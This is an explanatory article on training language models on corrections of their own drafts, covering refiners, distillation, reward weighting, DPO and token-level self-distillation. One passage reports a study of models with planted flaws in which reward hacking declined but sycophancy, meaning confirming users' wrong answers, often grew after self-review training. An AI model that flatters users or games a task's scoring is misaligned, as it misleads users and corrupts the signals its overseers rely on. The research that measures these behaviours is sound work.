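# Training language models on corrections of their own answers

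## What it means to train a model on corrections of its own answers

Training on corrections is a way to improve a language model after pretraining. The model answers a prompt, a corrector produces a better version of the answer, and training makes the model more likely to give the better version on its first try. The corrector can be a person or a second model. In much recent work, it is the same model, given information it lacked when it wrote the answer, such as an error message or a known solution.

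A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, and researchers call the model being trained, viewed this way, the *policy*. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training changes $\theta$, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

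### The loop

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n.

1. The policy samples a *draft* $y$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. Here the draft is `return list(range(1, n))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so for n = 5 the function returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and leaves out the 5.
2. A *refiner* receives the prompt, the draft and perhaps some further information $c$, such as the remark "n is missing" or the output of a failed test. This extra information is *privileged context*: the refiner has it during training, and the policy will not have it in use.
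3. The refiner writes a *correction* $y'$, in this case `return list(range(1, n + 1))`.
4. A filter may throw out bad corrections. For code the natural filter is a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a complete answer. It could run the function with n = 5 and compare the output with the right list.
5. A training step raises $\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$, the probability of the correction given the prompt alone. The draft and the remark drop out of the input.

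Raising the probability of a given target text is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers also use SFT to train models on answers written by human experts, and training on corrections differs only in where the target text comes from.

*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this order closely, with models that take images as well as text. It keeps correct drafts as they are. When a draft is incorrect, the policy itself writes the correction while seeing a *reference solution* (a known good answer, here an expert's), and only corrections that pass the verifier are used for training. Other methods drop a step, most often the fourth, because no automatic check exists for an essay or a conversation. Even for code, a verifier can miss errors that its tests don't cover. A verifier that tested only n = 0 would accept both the faulty draft and the correction,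 since both return an empty list.

### Revising without training

A model can also revise its answers during use and skip step 5. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and rewrote it using the feedback, for up to four rounds, with no change to its parameters. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

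In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Only 74.8% of its drafts were right, so if both figures cover the same problems, at least three quarters of the wrong answers received that feedback. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5%. The content of the feedback also mattered when ChatGPT rewrote text to reverse its sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

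This kind of revision improves only the answers it is applied to. Each answer takes several passes through the model, and if the help came from a user's remark or an expert's solution, the model won't have it for the next user's question. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes refinement at the time of use, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, from training, which stores the improvement in them.

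In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that practice at revising barely improved a model's first drafts. They rewarded the model over a two-turn exchange in which it drafted an answer, received a critique and tried again. Its second attempts got better because it had learned to use critiques, which is a different skill from answering well without them. Their remedy is step 5, which trains the policy to produce the second attempt from the original prompt. They say this "compiles away" the need for feedback. In the running example, the policy learns to write `n + 1` the first time, without anyone pointing out the missing number.

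### Where the idea came from

Researchers have trained models to keep the benefit of a helpful context without needing the context itself since at least 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations to make a model behave like a polite, helpful assistant. The prompt was 4,600 words long, so it took up room in the model's limited input and required extra computation at every use. They therefore trained the model to match, without the prompt, the predictions it made with the prompt, and called this procedure *context distillation*. Some of the prompt's benefit was lost, as human judges preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

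*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the procedure to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, which measured overlap with reference answers, a model scored 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them. After training, it scored 34.7 without them, recovering about three quarters of the gap. This is encouraging for step 5, but an instruction applies to every input of a task, while the remark "n is missing" applies to one draft. At best, a policy can learn a habit from such a remark, like getting the endpoint right.

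Unlike context distillation, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) starts with a draft to correct. A person comments on a model's answer, a model writes several refinements, and fine-tuning on the best one teaches a model to produce it from the input alone. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the person's comments with the model's own critiques, guided by a short list of written principles.

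*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to reason using known answers instead of the human feedback that Scheurer and colleagues used. For each question, the model writes a rationale (a step-by-step argument) and then a final answer. The method keeps every rationale that ends in the right answer. Where the model fails, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. Fine-tuning then uses the new rationale with the hint removed, as if the model had found the argument unaided. The next round collects new rationales from the improved model, but fine-tunes the original model on them to avoid overfitting. Without the hints, the model stops improving because it never learns from questions it cannot yet solve.

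The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. After training with STaR, it scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This was 12.5 points higher than the same model fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after sixteen rounds, though at the start it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. Researchers call it a *cold start* when almost none of the policy's drafts are correct at the beginning of training.

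Unlike the loop above, STaR starts the second attempt afresh instead of editing the failed draft. It also checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales that lead to right answers are better, and on average they probably are. But CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a bad argument can reach the right one by chance or by following a hint in the prompt.

### Refiners and their uses

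The simplest refiner is the current policy with privileged context, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. It writes corrections in the policy's own style, and it can get better or worse with every update. Another option is a *reference model*, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines as a frozen copy of the policy, usually a snapshot from after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. (It is unrelated to a reference solution.) A third option is a slowly updated copy, whose parameters move a small step towards the policy's at each update. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found that such a copy made training more stable.

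A stronger model can correct the answers when the policy cannot. Zhang and colleagues use one because small models often fail to correct their own drafts. A person can also rewrite the answers, but more often writes feedback for a model to use in rewriting them. Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" to include methods with outside teachers and verifiers, as long as no people take part in the loop. A method with that label may therefore not rely on the model to correct itself.

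Most of the methods so far use the refiner's output as a target to imitate, but the refiner can also score the policy's draft. In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the refiner goes through the draft token by token and computes how probable each next token is with the feedback in context, without writing anything itself. A copy of the policy in this role is called a *self-teacher*. In their example, the prompt asked for the numbers from 1 to n, the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in context, the probabilities dropped at a few tokens and stayed about the same elsewhere. The running example has the opposite feedback, so one would expect the closing bracket after `n` to become less probable and a plus sign more probable.

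The usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under that distribution to its probability under the other. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the self-teacher gives the plus sign 90% and the bracket 10%, while the policy gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37 when averaged over the self-teacher's choices and 0.51 when averaged over the policy's. Methods differ in which average they use.

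The third use of corrections is as a *regulariser*, an extra training term that limits unwanted change while another signal, typically a reward, drives improvement. The standard regulariser penalises KL divergence from the reference model, which keeps the policy coherent but also holds it near its starting point. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen reference model to repair the policy's draft with as few edits as possible, and trains the policy towards the repaired text. When the draft is sound, the reference model repeats it and the regulariser has almost no effect.

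### Imitation, reward and the policy's own text

Training is *on-policy* when it uses text sampled from the current policy, and *off-policy* when the text comes from anywhere else. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT on experts' answers as "inherently off-policy". An expert might solve the running example with a loop, a docstring and different variable names. Training on that answer changes the policy's probabilities for dozens of tokens unrelated to the bug, and such wide changes can damage the model's existing abilities.

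Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. A common method, *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If three of eight answers pass the test, the average is 0.375, so each passing answer scores +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. Many versions also divide these scores by the spread of the rewards. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) lists this weakness among the method's main limits. At a cold start, every answer in the group fails on nearly every prompt.

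Corrections promise a middle way between the two. A refiner can turn a failed draft into a right answer that the policy would rarely have sampled, while keeping most of the policy's own text. The correction in the example adds about three tokens. It is still off-policy in the strict sense, because even if the policy wrote it, it did so with a draft and a remark in its context. Drafts also become off-policy as training continues, as Song and Zheng (2026) note of text from earlier versions of the policy in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

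### Reliability and drift

All this depends on the corrections being better than the drafts. Cui and colleagues say that self-teaching assumes evaluating an answer is easier than generating one. The maths results of Madaan and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when the evaluator has no new information. Two numbers describe a refiner's reliability: the *repair rate*, which is the share of wrong drafts it makes right, and the *break rate*, which is the share of right drafts it makes wrong. A refiner that repairs 30% and breaks 5% raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points if half the drafts are right, but lowers it by 1.5 points if 90% are right.

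Revision makes drafts worse often enough to matter. In one set-up of *Return or Revise?* (2026), an experiment on question answering with retrieved documents, revision repaired 9.32% of all drafts and damaged 3.05%. Ma and colleagues found that corrections worse than the draft became more frequent as their policy improved, and they filter those out by reward. Without a trustworthy reward or verifier, the bad corrections go into the training data with the good ones. Song and Zheng point out a further difficulty for a refiner that only scores, which is that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance on how to continue after a wrong opening.

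Training on a correction raises the probability of the whole text, including whatever the refiner added along with the fix. If the refiner puts a comment above every function, the policy will learn to write comments. *Drift* is this kind of change, in the policy or the refiner, that the training objective does not specify. It can affect much more than style. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models with deliberately planted flaws, told them to review their drafts and provide an improved final version, and fine-tuned them on the results. Although the instruction mentioned neither behavior, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring) usually declined, while sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer) more often grew.

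## The mathematics of training on a corrected answer

We can judge corrections as training targets by comparing them with an ideal target, which Zhang and colleagues derive for tasks that have a verifier. The ideal target is the policy's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Sampling from it takes a great deal of compute when the policy is weak. Corrections are a substitute that takes less compute, and they differ from the ideal in ways that we can partly calculate.

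### The ideal target

Fix one prompt $x$, and let $v(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal target is the distribution $\pi$ that gets the most answers accepted while staying near the current policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[v(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the share of accepted answers. The second is a charge for distance from the current policy, and $\beta$ sets the price. To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative for each answer to zero:

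$$v(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}+1\right]-\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

Every right answer therefore gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over every wrong one. Write $Z$ for the draft success rate, the probability that a draft from the current policy passes. The probability left on wrong answers is then

$$\frac{1-Z}{Z\,e^{1/\beta}+1-Z}.$$

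With $Z=0.05$, this is 87% at $\beta=1$, 11% at $\beta=0.2$ and less than 0.1% at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero the wrong answers disappear, and what remains is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(y)}{Z}.$$

The target is the current policy restricted to right answers and rescaled to sum to one. If the policy gives the only two right answers probabilities of 3% and 2%, the target gives them 60% and 40%. The target stays close to the policy in the sense that it preserves the relative probabilities of right answers.

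SFT on an expert's answer ignores those preferences and gives the expert's text a probability of 100%. If the policy had a one-in-a-million chance of writing that text, the ideal target would give it a probability of 0.002%, so SFT overweights it by a factor of 50,000. The factor is far larger for a long answer. Zhang and colleagues use this factor to explain why SFT can teach a task from scratch and why it makes models forget.

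*Rejection sampling* draws from the ideal target exactly. It samples drafts until one passes and trains on that one. The chance that the first success comes at draft $k$ is $(1-Z)^{k-1}Z$, so the average number of drafts is $1/Z$. At $Z=0.05$ that is 20 drafts for each one kept. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, reading the time from a picture of a clock, a 3-billion-parameter model got 0.03% of its first drafts right, which works out to about 3,300 drafts for each one kept.

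### How revision raises the yield

Revision gives failed drafts a second chance, so an attempt now consists of a draft and, if it fails, one correction. If $r$ is the repair rate, the *yield* $S$, the probability that an attempt ends in an accepted target, is

$$S=Z+(1-Z)\,r.$$

For $Z=0.05$ and $r=0.6$, this gives $0.05+0.95\times0.6=0.62$. The average number of attempts per target falls from 20 to about 1.6.

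Each attempt takes more compute, because 95% of the drafts now need a second generation pass. That makes 1.95 passes per attempt and about 3.1 per target, still far below 20. After any failure, the next pass can go to a revision, which succeeds with probability $r$, or to a fresh draft, which succeeds with probability $Z$. Revision takes less compute per target whenever $r$ is larger than $Z$, ignoring the extra compute needed to read a longer prompt.

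On the clock task, the same small model repaired 57% of its failed drafts when it could see a reference solution, so almost all of the yield came from repairs. On counting objects in images, 66% of its first drafts were right, and revision raised the yield to 92%. The gain is greatest at a cold start, if the refiner can make the repairs.

The formula assumes that a verifier keeps right drafts from the refiner and discards corrections that are still wrong. Without a verifier, the refiner revises everything. If its break rate is $b$, the share of right targets becomes $Z(1-b)+(1-Z)r$. With $b=0.05$ that is again about 0.62, but the other 38% are now wrong answers in the training data, whereas with a verifier they only wasted computation.

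Even the accepted corrections do not follow the ideal distribution, because the refiner may favor right answers that the policy would rarely give on its own. Zhang and colleagues measure this gap with *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, but they do not bound it mathematically. For the smaller model, the median perplexity was 1.30 for its own failed drafts (a typical token probability of 77%), 1.62 for its corrections (62%) and 5.33 for the expert's answers (19%). The corrections were thus much closer to the policy than the expert's answers, though not as close as the policy's own drafts.

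The mix of prompts also changes, because each prompt supplies targets in proportion to its yield. A prompt whose drafts and repairs always fail drops out of training.

### Weighting corrections by reward

Song and colleagues want to raise the expected reward of a first draft $y$ given a prompt $x$, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)]$. The reward $R$ can be a verifier's 0 or 1 or a judge's grade. This is difficult because the corrections come from a different distribution. The policy samples the correction $y'$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid x')$, where $x'$ is a longer prompt that contains $x$, the draft and a critique, while $J$ depends on $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$.

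Their distillation objective has two parts left open, a denominator $q$ and a score $A$:

$$\ell(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\left[\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{q(y')}\,A(y')\right]$$

Set $A$ to the reward and $q$ to the probability with which the correction was in fact drawn, $\pi(y'\mid x')$. The fraction is then an *importance weight*, which corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution. An answer that appears ten times as often with the critique as without it counts for a tenth. Writing the average out as a sum shows that this works exactly:

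$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x')\,\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x')}\,R(y')=\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,R(y')=J(\pi)$$

The only condition is that every answer the policy could give alone has some chance of appearing as a correction. Holding the sampling probabilities fixed and taking the gradient gives the training update, with $w$ for the weight:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\,w(y')\,R(y')\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\big]$$

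The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $y'$ more probable, and an SFT step on $y'$ moves the parameters in the same direction. Reinforcement learning on corrections therefore differs from SFT on corrections only in the number that multiplies each step.

The weighted update is correct on average but nearly useless in practice for long answers, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is 0.98 for each of 200 tokens, meaning each token is slightly less probable without the critique, the weight is $0.98^{200}\approx0.018$. If the ratio is 1.02, the weight is about 52, which is roughly 3,000 times as large. As a result, most corrections have almost no effect on the update, and occasionally a single correction dominates it.

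Song and colleagues measured the ratios on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. The log ratio averaged 0.129 per token and 142 per answer, which corresponds to a ratio of more than $10^{61}$ for the whole answer. The usual remedy is to clip the weight to a narrow range around 1. The researchers tried two forms of clipping, but training was still less stable than with no weight.

They therefore drop the weight. In the objective, this means setting $q$ to a frozen copy of $\pi(y'\mid x)$, so that the fraction equals 1 and the update becomes

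$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\,A(y')\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\big].$$

This update is biased: even on average, it no longer points in the direction of higher expected reward. In a toy example, a prompt has a short right answer, a long right answer and a wrong answer, and the refiner is much more likely to produce the long one. Each answer is a single option with its own adjustable score, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average update to each score is then as follows.

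| Answer | Policy's probability | Refiner's probability | Push with the weight | Push without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 30% | 10% | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Long, right | 10% | 80% | +0.06 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 60% | 10% | −0.24 | −0.54 |

Both updates make the wrong answer less probable, and the unweighted one does so faster. But the unweighted update also makes a right answer less probable because the refiner seldom writes it. The policy therefore learns the refiner's preferences along with its accuracy, even though the reward doesn't favor those preferences.

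*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) cites classical results that guarantee improvement from an unweighted update if the sampling distribution is close enough to the policy. A log ratio of 142 is not close, so the case for dropping the weight is mainly empirical. Song and colleagues found that the variance did more harm than the bias.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, test instead whether an update leaves the best policy unchanged. For a broad class of updates on text from a fixed source, they prove that there are only two general ways to pass. One is to weight whole answers, which has the variance just described. The other is to add a KL penalty and subtract the right constant from the penalized reward. This works because, at the optimum, $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$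 is the reference model, so the penalized reward $R(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ is the same for every answer. Subtracting that constant makes every score zero, so the update leaves the best policy unchanged regardless of who wrote the answers.

Song and colleagues drop the weight and set the KL penalty to zero, so this result gives no general guarantee for their update. Their update does stop changing the model in the most important case, when all the drafts and corrections are correct.

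### Choosing the baseline

In practice $A$ is the reward minus a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, which is subtracted to make the update less noisy. With exact importance weights, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, because the weighted average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ is zero. It equals the gradient of a sum of probabilities, and that sum is always one.

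The obvious baseline, borrowed from GRPO, is the average reward of the group of corrections. Song and colleagues show that it fails when the refiner is good. If all $N$ corrections to a prompt are right, each one scores $1-1=0$ and the policy learns nothing, just as when all are wrong. When each correction is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of an empty update is

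$$p^N+(1-p)^N.$$

With eight corrections and $p=0.95$, this probability is about 66%. At $p=0.99$ it is 92%, and at $p=0.6$ it is under 2%. The more reliable the refiner, the less often the policy learns from it. The groups that produce an update also help little. If seven corrections are right and one is wrong, the right ones score +0.125 each and the wrong one −0.875, so half of the update's total weight goes toward making one bad correction less likely.

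They solve this by using the drafts' average reward as the baseline. If two of eight drafts were right, the baseline is 0.25. If all eight corrections are right, each scores +0.75, and the signal shrinks only as the drafts improve. They also considered subtracting each draft's reward from its correction's reward. That gives zero whenever both are right, even if the other drafts were wrong, and it is usually noisier because it replaces an average of eight rewards with a single one.

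Once the weight is gone, however, the baseline is no longer neutral. Let $\bar r_0$ be the average reward of the drafts and $\bar r_1$ that of the corrections. Then

$$R(y')-\bar r_0=\big(R(y')-\bar r_1\big)+\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big).$$

The first bracket is the GRPO-style score. The second bracket is the same for every correction, right or wrong, so it is plain SFT on all of them, with a strength equal to the improvement from feedback. Cao and colleagues find the same decomposition for a baseline lowered by a constant, and show that the added SFT term keeps the policy near answers for which there is data. With $\bar r_0=0.25$ and $\bar r_1=0.95$, the SFT term has strength 0.70. A right correction scores $0.05+0.70=0.75$, and a wrong one scores $-0.95+0.70=-0.25$.

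These scores shift as training proceeds. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out how moving a baseline redistributes weight between right and wrong answers when the reward is 0 or 1. Raising the baseline weakens the reinforcement of right answers and strengthens the suppression of wrong ones by the same amount. When 90% of the drafts are right, a right correction scores only +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. If 95% of the corrections are right, the wrong ones account for less than 2% of the total push when a quarter of the drafts are right, and about a third when 90% are.

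Pushing down wrong answers without an importance weight is risky. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can go on pushing a wrong answer down forever. In on-policy training the push stops when the policy stops giving the answer, because the answer is no longer sampled. But a refiner can keep producing a wrong correction that the policy would never give. Le Roux and colleagues propose keeping full strength for right answers and multiplying the push on wrong ones by the importance weight, capped at 1, so a wrong correction with a weight of 0.018 gets 1.8% of the push. They tested this on stored answers to mathematics problems, not on corrections, but the same argument applies to corrections.

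If the baseline is zero, the reward is 0 or 1, and the weight is dropped, each right correction scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. The wrong corrections then have no effect on training. This is plain SFT on successful corrections, the method Zhang and colleagues use. It is a special case of the objective of Song and colleagues, who found that this special case did worse than the versions with a baseline.

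SFT on successes does have a guarantee of its own. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof from the inequality $u\geq1+\log u$. Put the importance weight in place of $u$, multiply by the reward, and take the average:

$$J(\pi)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[R(y')\,(1+\log w(y'))\big]$$

With the source of the corrections held fixed, training can change only the term $R(y')\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ on the right-hand side. Maximizing that term is SFT on the successful corrections, so SFT raises a lower bound on the true objective. The bound is close to the objective when the weights are near 1. For the 200-token answer above, the weight is 0.018 and the bound replaces it with −3.0, so the guarantee is weak for long answers.

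### Corrections as preference pairs

SFT on corrections throws the failed draft away. A preference pair keeps it, with the correction as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. The standard loss for such pairs is *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y')-r_\theta(x,y)\big),\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

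Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $r_\theta$ measures how far training has raised an answer's log probability above its value under the reference model. At the start both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the correction gains on the draft, and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

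The contrast adds the subtraction in the last bracket. In the running example, the draft and the correction both begin with `return list(range(1, n`. The log probability of that opening appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the training signal at the point where one answer closes the parenthesis and the other adds 1. The cancellation is exact only up to this first difference, because after it even identical tokens follow different text and can have different log probabilities.

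SFT has no such cancellation. Suppose the policy writes the opening half the time, then closes the bracket in 70% of cases and adds a plus sign in 30%. Ignoring the remaining tokens, the draft has a probability of 35% and the correction 15%. If SFT on the correction raises the opening to 90% and makes the two continuations equally likely, the correction and the faulty draft both rise to 45%. Lin and Han (2026) observed this effect in *Surgical Post-Training*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro fix about 4,000 failed mathematics answers from Qwen3-8B with as few edits as possible. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the corrections alone, the failed drafts also became more probable.

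Not every advantage of DPO comes from the contrast between the correction and the draft. In the same experiments, SFT on the corrections steadily weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, and DPO did not. Lin and Han then trained with the loss $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y'))$, which uses the reference model but leaves out the draft, and it preserved the ability just as well as DPO. They attribute this to a factor of $1-\sigma(r_\theta)$ in the gradient, which starts at one half and shrinks as the correction becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. Their description of SFT as pushing with constant force slightly overstates the difference, since SFT's gradient also shrinks as an answer's probability approaches one. But the comparison shows that the reference model, not the rejected draft, prevented the forgetting.

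A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the correction's log probability by 10 and lowering the draft's by 10 brings the loss to 0.13. Lowering the correction's by 5 and the draft's by 25 gives the same loss, yet leaves the policy less likely to write the correction than before training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss can keep falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Late in Lin and Han's DPO runs, the drafts' probabilities dropped sharply while those of the corrections stopped growing. Their alternative gives each answer its own term, $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y'))-\log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y))$, so that a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on the other, but the shared opening no longer cancels exactly when the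 two terms differ in strength.

Preference pairs also make a refiner's mistakes do more harm. If the refiner turns a correct draft into a wrong answer and no verifier catches the error, SFT trains the policy to give the wrong answer. DPO does the same and also lowers the probability of the correct one.

Even a sound correction can differ from the draft in ways unrelated to the error. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a model trained on a pair of answers learns whatever differs between them, so small revisions are better. They had GPT-4-turbo minimally revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging. On average, the original and revised answers shared only 43% of their distinct tokens, though this was more than in any of their other datasets, including one that paired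 two answers from the same model (39%).

In one of their examples, about a table of five restaurants, the draft gave the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrected the count, but it was also longer and added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", and DPO cannot distinguish the correction from these other changes.

Flourishes in a correction can count for more than the fix itself, because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the probability of the one decisive token from 30% to 99%, the correction's log probability goes up by 1.2. If the refiner also added 100 tokens of commentary, raising the probability of each by a factor of 1.05 adds another 4.9. When corrections are usually longer than drafts, the policy can easily lower the loss by writing more.

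Limiting the size of the edits helps, but it can still let through corrections that make the answer much longer. Lin and Han discard a pair when more than 60% of the correction falls outside the longest sequence of tokens that it shares, in order, with the draft. A correction that keeps the whole draft and adds an equal amount of new text doubles the answer's length but still passes, because only 50% of it falls outside that sequence.

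## The mathematics of using the refiner as a scorer or a regulariser

A refiner can guide training without writing text for the policy to copy. In Hübotter and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), a self-teacher scores the policy's own draft token by token. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO), a refiner learns to improve drafts, and the policy learns to write drafts that leave the refiner little to improve. Neither method needs a verifier to approve a finished correction, so both depend on the refiner differently than SFT on corrections does.

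### The SDPO loss and its gradient

The self-teacher, which is the policy with feedback $c$ in its prompt, reads the finished draft in a single pass. This is much faster than writing a new answer. Write $y_{<t}$ for the part of the draft before position $t$, and

$$p_t(a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t(a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c,y_{<t})$$

for the probabilities that the policy and the self-teacher give to token $a$ at that position. The loss adds up their disagreement over the draft:

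$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,\mathrm{stopgrad}(q_t)\big)$$

The *stop-gradient* makes the optimizer treat $q_t$ as a constant. Both distributions come from the same parameters, so without it, training could lower the loss by changing either one. The model could learn to ignore feedback, which would make the self-teacher match the policy everywhere and bring the loss to zero without improving the drafts.

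The gradient takes a few lines. At one position, the product rule splits the gradient of $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ into two sums:

$$\sum_a \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,\nabla p(a)\;+\;\sum_a p(a)\,\nabla\log p(a)$$

The second sum equals $\sum_a\nabla p(a)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. In the first, $\nabla p(a)$ equals $p(a)\nabla\log p(a)$. A step that lowers the loss therefore moves the parameters along

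$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t}\big[A_t(a)\,\nabla\log p_t(a)\big],\qquad A_t(a)=\log\frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)}.$$

This is a *policy gradient*, the standard update in reinforcement learning. It multiplies the direction that makes a token more probable by the token's *advantage*, which measures how much better the token is than average. SDPO replaces the advantage with the log ratio of the two probabilities.

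In the running example, the draft has reached `return list(range(1, n` and the remark is "n is missing". Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Policy | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| Plus sign | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1.95 |
| All others | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 |

GRPO gives every token in a draft the same score, such as −0.375, even tokens like `return` and `list` that also belong in the right answer. SDPO's scores are close to zero wherever the remark makes no difference. SDPO also scores tokens that the policy did not write, like the plus sign. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues score only the policy's 20 or 100 most probable tokens at each position and pool the rest into one entry. With the top 100 tokens, a 200-token answer gets 20,200 scores. SDPO's scores also don't all become zero when every draft fails, as GRPO's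 do.

### Scoring the tokens the policy did not write

A version that needs less computation scores only the token in the draft. Song and Zheng point out that a low score makes a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. When the draft contains the closing bracket, its score of −1.79 lowers the bracket's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The plus sign's logit gets a push of +0.18, and the remaining tokens' logits get a total of +0.54, although the self-teacher disfavors those tokens too.

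When every token is scored, the plus sign gets +0.29 and the remaining tokens get +0.18. The remaining tokens still rise because each token's change depends on its advantage relative to the average, which is −1.00 here.

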